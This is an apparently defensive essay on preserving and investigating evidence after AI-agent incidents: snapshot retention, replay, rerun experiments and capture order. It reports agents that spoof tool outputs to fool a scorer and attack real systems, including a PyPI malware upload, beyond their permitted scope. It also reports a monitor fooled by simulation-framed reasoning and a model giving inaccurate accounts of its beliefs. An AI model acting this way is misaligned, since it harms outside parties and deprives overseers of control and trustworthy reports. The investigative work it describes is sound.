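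Recent incidents suggest that a retention period of a few weeks would be too short. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A laboratory that deleted its records after 90 days would have had none left to examine in the Google case.

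Keeping every snapshot for a year takes a lot of storage, however. Copying 80 GB of memory every 15 minutes during a three-day test produces 288 copies, or 23 TB. A laboratory that ran one such test a week and stored full copies would have about 1.2 PB by the end of the year, and a strict lock would prevent it from freeing any of that space early.

Most locks can be extended but not shortened, so it seems best to start with about six months and extend the lock for any run that produces an alert or a complaint. Six months is longer than both delays in the TechRadar article, though two examples are weak evidence for choosing a number. A legal duty to preserve evidence could also require an extension.

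### When the original record is false or incomplete

Immutable storage preserves false records as well as true ones. If the agent hides a program from the capture software, the snapshot will omit the program but still have a valid hash, signature and timestamp. Crosby and Wallach accept the same limit for logs, since a malicious machine can always submit bad data.

The best remedy is to record activity from outside the system the agent controls. In the sealed room, a device attached to the network cables can copy all traffic without accepting commands from the servers. The storage unit can record every disk write, and the power supply can record when each machine was on. An agent that controls a server can falsify that server's log of what it sent, but it would also have to defeat the separate device to make the network recording match.

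The TechRadar article gives similar advice to companies that agents might attack. It recommends that they rely on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent can't reach, and treat the agent's own account as an unverified claim. Volkov's *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* describes how Palisade, a research organization that builds demonstrations of AI risks, also uses independent tracing and stores comprehensive data.

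Outside recording doesn't cover everything. A network recorder captures encrypted traffic without revealing its contents, and it can't record what happens inside a processor. A missing record can still be informative if the laboratory knows when to expect one. If the monitor normally writes an entry every ten seconds and the log has none between 14:00 and 14:20, investigators know to examine those 20 minutes, even though the log doesn't show what happened.

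### Another copy of the weights to steal

Storing three copies of a full snapshot adds three places from which a thief could steal the weights, and perhaps passwords. A snapshot system copies the weights, so it falls under the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA that operators pay particular attention to any channel that could create such copies.

If the laboratory has checked that the running weights match a stored checkpoint, a snapshot can include the checkpoint's hash instead of another copy of the weights. The laboratory should also encrypt whatever it stores. Schneier and Kelsey's log computes its hash chain from the encrypted entries, so someone can check the chain without reading the entries. Snapshots can work the same way, so the people who keep the copies can verify them without access to the weights.

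The decryption key then needs as much protection as the weights. One option is to split it among several people so that no one person can use it. In a common method, the software hides the key in a random curve and gives each person one point on it. With a curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *key* + *ax* + *bx*²,

any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, while two points reveal nothing about it. (The real calculation uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) If five people each receive a point, any three can recover the key together, and a thief would have to rob or persuade three of them.

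Splitting the key creates a risk of losing it. Suppose five people each hold a share, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing theirs. If recovery requires all five shares, the laboratory has a 23 percent chance of losing the key. If any three are enough, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent.

Splitting the key no longer protects it once three people have entered their shares into a computer. They should use a clean, isolated machine, and the laboratory should take the same precautions with any snapshot they open there as with the original system.

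### Preserving a dangerous model

A laboratory might decide after an incident that a model is too dangerous to keep but be unable to delete the locked copies for another five months. During that time, someone could steal a copy or carelessly restore the model.

Access rules address the second possibility. They should specify who may approve a restoration, for what purpose, and on which isolated machines, and approvals should go into the same append-only log. When the model has no further use as evidence, the laboratory can destroy the decryption key, which leaves the locked files in place but practically unreadable. If the key is split three-of-five, at least three people must destroy their shares, and any assembled copies of the key must be destroyed too.

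Some developers want to keep models for other reasons. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It cited several drawbacks of retiring models, including that it makes older ones unavailable for research and that it might go against models' morally relevant interests, if they have any.

Write-once storage and offline copies would help Anthropic keep that promise, but expiry dates would not, because the promise lasts as long as the company does. Anthropic therefore has to guard a growing collection of weights for as long as it exists. The risk from theft is probably modest for older models, which are usually weaker than those already available elsewhere. It would be greater for a model whose safeguards Anthropic had to strengthen after release, since a thief could run the model without those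 safeguards.

### Personal data in a locked snapshot

Snapshots can contain personal data, such as users' conversations, operators' names or the messages an agent sent to strangers. Privacy laws in many countries let people ask an organization to delete such data, but a strict retention lock prevents the organization from complying until the lock expires.

Most measures to protect personal data have to be in place before the snapshot is taken. Test environments should use data about invented people where possible, and the laboratory should choose the shortest lock period that still covers the likely delay in discovering an incident. It can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. Whether a regulator accepts this as deletion depends on the applicable law, so the laboratory should find out before it sets the lock.

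Hash trees make deletion easier once a lock has expired, because the laboratory can remove one block and keep its hash, and the rest of the snapshot will still match the signed root. Crosby and Wallach extended this idea to logs, so that a server can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. If a deleted record was short, someone could still work out its contents from the remaining hash, for example by hashing every possible telephone number until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a random value to each record before hashing it and delete that value along with the record.

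## How investigators reconstruct an incident from preserved state

Suppose the laboratory in the running example has stopped the test and locked away its snapshots, logs and network recordings. An investigator who wants to know what the agent did after it took over the server mostly has to read and replay these records. To find out why it acted that way, she has to run the agent again under changed conditions.

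### Restoring a working copy

The investigator starts by recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the copy the agent couldn't reach. She also checks the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence and when. Even if the hashes match, she marks everything captured through the compromised server as unverified.

Investigators work only on a copy of the snapshot, because a restored machine starts changing its own disk within seconds. Before starting the copy, they search its disks and memory for hidden programs, deleted files and passwords. The agent can't interfere with this search, since nothing in the copy is running.

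If an investigator needs the system to run, she restores it in a separate isolated room. The copied memory may contain passwords that still work, which the laboratory should cancel before the restart, and half-finished commands that would continue as soon as the machine starts. She also sets the machine's clock to the time of the capture. Otherwise, certificates may have expired, overdue jobs may all start at once, and the agent may detect that weeks have passed.

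### Building a timeline

Each machine stamps its log entries with its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree. If the network recorder logged the start of a transfer at 14:03:10 and the server logged it at 14:05:00, the server's clock was 110 seconds ahead of the recorder's. The investigator can correct the server's other entries by that amount, but she needs several matching pairs of entries, since an agent with administrator rights could have reset the clock partway through. If no clock is reliable, she can still order some events by working out which had to happen first, since an agent must find a password before using it, for example.

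After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave METR transcripts that had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those within the limits of time and computing power. METR estimated them and checked its method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

Investigators also need to estimate how much is missing from a timeline. METR could do this only because the agents' message board and the transcripts were separate records. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. For a sample of 100, an estimate near 90 percent has a margin of error of about six points.

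Some entries were also false. The agents had learned to replace part of the system that ran their tool calls, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear cases in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were all small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents did this to fool the automatic scorer, but it can also fool an investigator who relies on the same transcript.

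The model's own replies are easier to check than tool results. An investigator who has the model's weights can run the recorded text through the model and see how likely each token was. A long passage that the model would almost never have written suggests that somebody edited the log or that the weights are the wrong ones. Tool results come from other programs, so the investigator has to compare them with network and disk recordings made outside the agent's reach.

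Investigators should also find out whether similar incidents have happened before. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. In August 2026, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no other case as severe.

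The fourth incident dated from January, about seven months earlier. A laboratory that kept its records for only six months, the starting point suggested above, might already have lost them. This is a reason to keep transcripts longer, and they take up far less space than full snapshots.

### Replaying the recorded run

The method of analysing an intrusion by replaying a whole virtual machine goes back to *ReVirt* (Dunlap, King and colleagues, 2002). An intruder who took over the operating system could falsify ordinary logs, which also left out details needed to repeat what had happened. ReVirt ran the operating system inside a virtual machine and kept its log in the layer below.

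ReVirt recorded what came in from outside, such as keystrokes and network packets, and the exact point in the program at which each interruption occurred. A processor with the same starting state and the same inputs does the same thing again, so ReVirt could repeat a run instruction by instruction from a saved starting state without having recorded every instruction. Logging slowed programs by at most 8 percent, in addition to the slowdown from the virtual machine, and a single disk could hold several months of logs.

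In the running example, this kind of replay is reliable only up to the moment the agent broke through the virtual machine software, because from then on the agent controlled the layer that kept the log. Modern servers are also harder to replay because their processor cores share memory and the order in which they access it can vary, so the log has to record that order too.

The simplest way to replay an agent is to have the harness read each of the model's replies from the log instead of calling the model, then repeat the commands in the restored virtual machines. The investigator can pause at any step and look at the files and running programs, which can reveal what a command did, including in the background. But the replies are fixed, so the investigator has to run the model again to study what it would have done if something had been different.

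### Why a language model may not repeat itself

The server usually picks each token partly at random from the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the server always takes the most likely token, the same text often leads to different replies.

The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

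(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

An inference server handles many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the accelerator adds numbers, which can slightly change the result because of rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards follows from a different text.

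The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

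The researchers then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent with their own version.

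Splitting a model over a different number of accelerators can also change the order of the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) proposes routines that avoid this. They would help an investigator who has fewer accelerators than the original cluster had.

A laboratory can therefore make its agents largely repeatable, but it has to install batch-invariant routines and record the random seeds, software versions and hardware before the test. If it installed the routines afterwards, the reruns would agree with one another but might still differ from the original run.

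Repeating the incident exactly helps confirm what happened. To estimate how likely it was, the investigator needs to rerun it many times with different random seeds.

### A worked causal test

Suppose the network recording shows that the agent tried to break into the monitor, which was outside its task. The investigator notices a line in the prompt, left over from an earlier test, that could wrongly suggest every machine in the room is a target. She wants to know whether that line led to the attempt.

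She restores the snapshot taken shortly before the attempt and runs the agent 100 times with different random seeds. It attacks the monitor in 30 of the runs. She then corrects the line, changes nothing else, and runs the agent another 100 times from the same snapshot. (The server has to recompute the KV cache, because the old one reflects the old line.) This time the agent attacks the monitor in 6 runs.

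The difference is 30 − 6 = 24 percentage points. A common formula for the 95 percent interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. Here that gives

0.24 ± 1.96 √(0.0021 + 0.00056) ≈ 0.24 ± 0.10,

or about 14 to 34 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and the misleading line very probably made the attack more likely.

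The agent still attacked the monitor six times without the line, so the line doesn't fully explain the attacks. If the measured rates are right, at most 6 of every 30 attacks would have happened anyway, so at least 80 percent of them needed the line. The investigator can't tell whether the original attack did. She can say that it probably did, and that correcting the line would prevent most attacks of this kind but not all.

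Small tests are much less informative. If the agent had attacked the monitor in 6 of 20 runs with the original line and 1 of 20 with the corrected one, the difference would be about the same, but the interval would run from roughly 3 to 47 points. A larger test of 200 reruns, at 500,000 tokens each, would use 100 million tokens, which equals the token budget for one full attempt at AISI's simulated corporate attack.

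Testing many possible causes makes a false alarm more likely. If the investigator tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one. She should write down the causes she most suspects before testing, and repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

She should also change only one thing at a time. OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's conditions, but those conditions differed in both the instructions and the surrounding software. The comparison alone can't show how much of the reduction came from each.

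The choice of snapshot also affects what a rerun can show. By the time an agent attacks its monitor, the agent's notes may already list the monitor as a target. Correcting a faulty line in the prompt at that point leaves the notes unchanged, which could hide much of the line's effect. Starting from an earlier snapshot avoids this, but gives the reruns more time to diverge, and some may never reach the situation the investigator wants to study. It would be sensible to test from at least two snapshots.

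### What Anthropic's reruns found

In September, Anthropic published the most detailed causal tests of a 2026 incident. It had said in July that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet around it a simulation. To test this explanation, Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment in only 1 percent of its actions.

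Anthropic then added evidence that the network was real and restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload plan. The model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, much as before. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, the extra evidence should have reduced that rate.

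The model abandoned its original upload route only when it was told outright, in an added line, that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Its written reasoning accepted that the company was real, so Anthropic tested whether permission mattered more than realism:

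| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Domain record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Notice from the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining actions after the notice only read information. The comparison suggests that a practical remedy is to state clearly in the prompt which systems the agent may attack. None of the prompts in these incidents did so.

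In a third case, an internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original transcript is weak evidence that the model would reliably stop. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

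Anthropic also tested what it calls a "momentum effect". A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have weakened the reminder. An investigator who restarts an agent in the middle of an attack should expect some of this effect in every rerun.

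These tests have weaknesses. In reruns that lasted several turns, Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the tool results, and other language models judged most of the outcomes. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than the exact rates. This seems right, because a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

An automatic monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because references to a simulation in that reasoning led it to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Investigators reading transcripts could review an agent's actions without its explanations first, then read both together.

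### Tracing the behavior back to training

Rerunning a model from the middle of an incident can show what triggered an action, but not why the model was prone to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

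Preserved training checkpoints make some of this work possible. Anthropic had saved a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It continued training from that checkpoint with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that an impossible task can't be done, and compared the result with the finished Mythos 5 on 12 simulated scenarios. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, with higher scores meaning more bias, the version with the extra exercises averaged about 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1.

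Anthropic had removed a few such exercises from Mythos 5's training because of doubts about their quality and side effects. It now considers that a mistake, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The comparison shows that different training could have reduced the problem, but it doesn't establish that removing the exercises caused the incident.

### Using activations as evidence

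A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They might reveal information that is missing from the model's output. Ordinary logs don't include them, but an investigator with the weights and the exact tokens can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences.

Anthropic used two tools to interpret activations. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

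Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real, although the model's text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. The template lens also found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called the environment simulated, at 11.6 percent of token positions compared with 8.2 percent in a matched sample.

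Anthropic considers these results, on their own, only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The autoencoder can invent details. It may also be describing only the text, so "building a justification for continuing" might mean only that the model was writing an argument for continuing. To show that an internal doubt affected an action, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the action changed.

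Despite these findings, Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. I find that ranking hard to accept in this case. Both kinds of evidence depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, and the reruns gave good grounds to doubt that Mythos 5 had done so.

### What METR had to work with at OpenAI

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack mainly using a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. Neither source includes the memory or disks of the agents' virtual machines, so neither is a full state snapshot. METR could ask for more data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems itself.

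The original plan was a two-day visit, starting on July 29, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that this selection overrepresented the agents most involved in the attack. During METR's third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit.

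Other evidence no longer existed. When OpenAI replaced its Artifactory server on July 6, it erased the messages that agents had left there in June. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing. Many later transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' containers had reset.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the board but can't rule that out. An earlier locked copy would have given METR something to compare the July 20 copy with.

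OpenAI did not let METR query the internal research model, copies of which made up about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. That may be a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant that METR couldn't rerun the model to test what had caused its behavior. A laboratory could allow such tests but restrict them to an air-gapped room.

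OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning and removed some details about training and scale. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some judgements about drafting and redaction.

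### What the records could and could not explain

To investigate the agents' motives, METR had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer's code or in how the scorer worked. That seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent, while roughly 30 percent mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

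Transcripts alone would have given a misleading picture of the test. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a secret code obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting codes they had already worked out. An investigator would also need the harness and its settings to discover that the agents were mistaken.

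The volume of material also forced METR to rely on AI for much of its reading. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no deliberate lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Having a model from a different developer read the material as well would reduce this risk, although the two models might still make similar mistakes.

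At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR suspects an outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. Logs from the servers that ran the containers might have shown what stopped them.

OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, including the first misuse of Artifactory in April and the takeover of part of its cloud on July 19, both of which were outside METR's remit. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, and it didn't set out to confirm OpenAI's claims. But OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, so where the two reports agree, their findings aren't necessarily independent.

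### How AISI investigated its own incident

After the alert on July 28, AISI's staff looked through the agent's activity and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to a public software project. Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. AISI doesn't say in its summary of the incident whether anyone copied the machines' memory before ending the runs, or whether the investigation used a full state snapshot.

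AISI suggests several causes. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had told it not to deceive people or misuse its internet access. The faulty prompt may have contributed, but it can't be the only cause, because agents also misbehaved without it.

Comparing runs with and without the faulty prompt can't show how much the prompt contributed, since the runs may have differed in other ways, including the model and the agent's earlier steps. A test like the worked example would be more informative, provided AISI had kept enough state to restart the agent from a point before it went out of bounds. AISI's October 23 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the supply-chain attack and draws wider lessons about oversight.

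AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The checking function would have been useful to METR, which struggled to verify the summaries its analysis agents wrote.

### Where the evidence runs out

A snapshot can't restore the outside world. The maintainer who refused the agent's code now knows about the attack, so their first reaction can't be repeated. Websites change too, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. In a rerun, investigators have to replace these people and services with recorded replies or imitations, and these substitutes have the same weaknesses as in a closed test. For example, an imitation maintainer might accept code that the real one refused.

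The agent may also recognise that it is in a rerun. In Anthropic's later simulations of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5. In every run with such an action, the model had said that its surroundings were fake in some way, and this time it was right. The simulations therefore can't establish how often either model would take such actions on the real internet.

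Investigators can interrupt a rerun and ask the model what it is doing, but the answer depends partly on how they ask. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27 percent when told its answer would stay private. When it acknowledged possible harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time. At least some of its answers can't have been accurate reports of what it believed.

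Reruns can show that correcting a prompt makes an action less likely, or that the action persists when the model has strong evidence of harm, but they can't establish that the model intended the harm in the original run. To establish intent, investigators would first have to settle what it means for a model to hold a belief, which Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about. Even without knowing an agent's intent, a laboratory has reason to keep it isolated if it attacks a forbidden machine in 6 percent of runs with a correct prompt.

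## In what order to isolate, capture, shut down and restore

An investigator can replay only what the responders preserved, and preserving it can conflict with stopping the agent. If the engineer on duty in the running example cuts the power, every program stops almost at once, but the servers lose what was in memory. If the servers stay on, the engineer can copy the memory, but the agent may attack more machines or delete its traces in the meantime.

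### What each choice costs

Portland State University's course page *Incident Response* describes destroying evidence to stop an attack as the most common mistake in the field. Its example is switching off a computer whose memory holds the running programs, network state and encryption keys. The keys may matter most, because if the agent encrypted its files and kept the key only in memory, a disk copied after a power cut could be permanently unreadable.

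Waiting also gives the agent more time to act. At the median of 3.3 seconds per step in the Crab tests, an agent can take about 180 steps in ten minutes.

The usual compromise is to isolate the machine, copy its memory and only then remove the intruder. But *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) warns that disconnecting a machine may set off a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when it loses its network connection. Freezing the machine at the same moment prevents this, because a frozen program can't react. Guillotine's Severed level similarly cuts every port while keeping the memory readable.

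Responders can stop an AI agent from making new decisions by cutting the link between the servers that run its model and the servers that run its tools. This leaves the memory on both sides intact. The same step wouldn't stop ordinary malware, which carries its instructions with it. Programs the agent has already started will keep running, so responders still need to freeze the tool servers.

### The order of volatility

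Responders normally copy data in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. In Brezinski and Killalea's example, the processor's registers and caches come first, followed by the network tables, the list of running programs and main memory, then temporary files and the disk. Logs on other machines, the physical layout and archived media come last.

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* gives a slightly different order for collecting data that a power cut would erase. Responders first record the network connections, which may time out if left until later, and who is logged in. They then copy the memory and record which programs are running and which files are open. Finally, they record the network settings, which are less likely to change, and the time on the computer's clock, before moving on to the disks.

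Both guides tell responders to run their tools from protected media, since an intruder may have replaced the programs on the machine. NIST adds that even clean tools can return false data if the intruder has changed the core of the operating system. Brezinski and Killalea also advise collecting all the evidence before analyzing any of it. A team can work on several machines in parallel, but should work through each one step by step.

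An AI cluster has some kinds of data that neither guide covers. A reasonable order would be:

| Order | What to copy | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network connections and pending tool calls | Connections time out and calls finish |
| 2 | Memory of the tool servers and their virtual machines | Programs constantly overwrite it |
| 3 | Memory of the harness, including the current context | The harness shortens or replaces the text |
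| 4 | Accelerator memory, including the KV cache | The inference server reuses the space after a request |
| 5 | Temporary files and shared services, such as a package store | A restart or cleanup deletes them |
| 6 | Disks | The agent or ordinary software overwrites files |
| 7 | Logs and recordings outside the agent's reach | Their retention period ends |
| 8 | Cabling, firmware and hardware settings | Staff change them during repairs |

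Accelerator memory ranks below virtual machine memory, even though its volatility alone would put it near the top, because engineers can usually recompute the KV cache from the weights and the tokens but can't recompute a virtual machine's memory. Accelerator memory should move up if the responders suspect that the agent altered the cache or the loaded weights.

Staff can also capture disks earlier than in the standard order, which assumes that copying a disk is slow. If the storage unit takes snapshots in milliseconds, they can take one immediately and copy it elsewhere later.

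### The running example, minute by minute

Suppose the agent controls a server with 256 GB of memory. The monitor normally sends an entry through the diode every ten seconds, and a machine on the far side sounds an alarm if none arrives for a minute. Two authorised people are in the room, as the SL5 draft requires.

| Minute | What the responders do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start a written record and phone the incident lead | They may have to explain each action years later |
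| 1 | Open the switch between the tool servers and the other machines, and take a snapshot of every disk | The model can't send new commands, and a later wipe won't destroy the only copy |
| 2 | Pause the harness and all virtual machines on healthy servers, and make the storage unit refuse writes from the compromised server | Programs on the healthy servers can't react, and the agent's programs can't change the disks |
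| 3–10 | Copy the memory, starting with the compromised server | A power cut would erase it |
| 10–12 | Take a second disk snapshot and start copying both to a separate drive | The later snapshot is closer in time to the memory copies |
| 12–15 | Save the identity server's logs, then revoke passwords, keys and certificates | Revoking them changes the identity server's records |
| 15 | Cut power to the compromised server | The responders have copied what they can from it |
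| 20 | Notify security, legal staff and the laboratory's management | Legal deadlines may already be running |
| 20–60 | Hash and sign the copies, then shut down the other servers | The evidence needs a documented starting point |

The separate network recorder already has the compromised server's network connections, so nobody has to log in to the server to list them. The harness log lists the pending tool calls.

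The compromised server is the hardest to handle. A pause command would pass through software the agent controls, so responders can't rely on it. They can isolate the server, protect its disks and copy its memory with a tool on a read-only disc, but they have to mark the memory copy as unverified.

Copying 256 GB takes a little over two minutes at 2 GB per second, but 21 minutes on a hard disk that writes at 200 MB per second, well past the seven minutes in the plan. The laboratory should buy fast storage before the test and agree on a time limit. If the copy is unfinished at minute 10, the responders stop copying and cut the power.

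According to NIST, an ordinary shutdown may delete temporary files and give malicious programs a chance to remove evidence. Pulling the power cord avoids both problems but can corrupt open files, which matters less here because the responders already have disk snapshots. NIST recommends pulling the cord from the computer rather than from the wall, because the wall socket may feed a backup battery that would keep the machine running.

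The storage unit can copy the disks without the compromised server. Copying 2 TB at 200 MB per second takes about 2.8 hours, but the copying can continue after the servers are off.

Responders can wait 12 minutes to revoke credentials here because the connections are already cut and the credentials should work only inside the room. On a connected system, they should do it in the first minute or two, since anyone who has received a stolen credential can use it from elsewhere. In either case, they should revoke every credential the agent could have read, because the logs may not show every one it copied.

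### How AISI's response compares

AISI's response in July was quick, though slower than the one in this invented example. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the Tor alert. After finding the malicious code, AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

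The staff spent part of that hour establishing that something was wrong, a step the example leaves out. AISI had permitted internet access, so they had to check what the agent was doing before they could tell an attack from a legitimate download. In the sealed room, a silent monitor is enough reason to open a switch, and a false alarm only interrupts a test.

The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, about three days before the alert, and the response took an hour. Cutting the response to ten minutes would have shortened the whole episode by only around 1 percent, so earlier detection would have helped far more.

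AISI ended the runs as well as isolating the machines. Ending a run normally closes its programs and releases their memory, whereas pausing the virtual machines would have preserved that memory. But the agent was contacting real people, and stopping it quickly was clearly more important than keeping a perfect record. A laboratory can stop an agent quickly and still preserve its memory if it prepares a single command that pauses every virtual machine and blocks its traffic.

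### When shutdown should come first

Responders should cut the power immediately if the agent is causing serious harm and they can't stop it as quickly another way. The agent might, for example, be controlling machinery or sending out weights over a connection that nobody can find. Pulling the right network cable is better if someone can do it just as fast, because it preserves the contents of memory.

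A power cut is also justified if the agent is destroying evidence faster than the responders can save it. A program that erases 2 GB per second would destroy 480 GB during a four-minute memory copy. If the disks have no protected snapshot, cutting the power may save more evidence than copying the memory would.

Another reason to shut down before capturing memory is that the responders no longer know which machines they control. Guillotine goes Offline after a lost heartbeat, even though this erases the memory, because neither side can confirm that supervision still works. The loss is smaller than it seems, because a memory copy taken through a machine the agent controls might be false.

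Small risks add up during a slow capture. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of getting out in each minute, and the capture takes *t* minutes, the overall chance is

1 − 0.99^*t*.

Over 15 minutes, the chance of the system getting out is 14 percent. Most laboratories would probably accept this risk if the system could only reach another test machine, but not if it could reach the internet with a copy of the weights.

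Nobody can estimate such a probability reliably during an emergency. NIST therefore recommends writing down in advance the criteria for preserving memory, so that the person on duty can decide at once. The criteria should be observable events, such as "unknown outgoing traffic from a weight server", and the document should also list who may cut the power without asking. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let a test continue in June might have decided differently if they had had a written rule.

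Frequent snapshots make it easier to decide whether to cut power immediately. If the storage unit received a full memory copy three minutes before the alarm, an immediate power cut destroys about three minutes of evidence instead of days.

### Choosing a snapshot to restore

Restoring a clean copy over the original disks destroys anything the responders haven't copied, so engineers should finish copying first or restore onto other machines. Restoring right away is tempting because it gets the system working again. Brezinski and Killalea observed in 2002 that better tools for returning a machine to a known state had made this "easy option" more attractive, while collecting evidence remained difficult.

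The restored snapshot has to predate the fault, which may be much older than the alarm. In the example, the agent took over the server at 14:00 and the alarm sounded at 14:20, but the agent might have planted a script at 11:00 that made the takeover possible. Restoring a snapshot from 13:45 would bring the script back.

Engineers find the earliest unauthorised change on the timeline and choose the last snapshot made before it. They then search that snapshot for the same change and related ones, and choose an earlier one if they find any.

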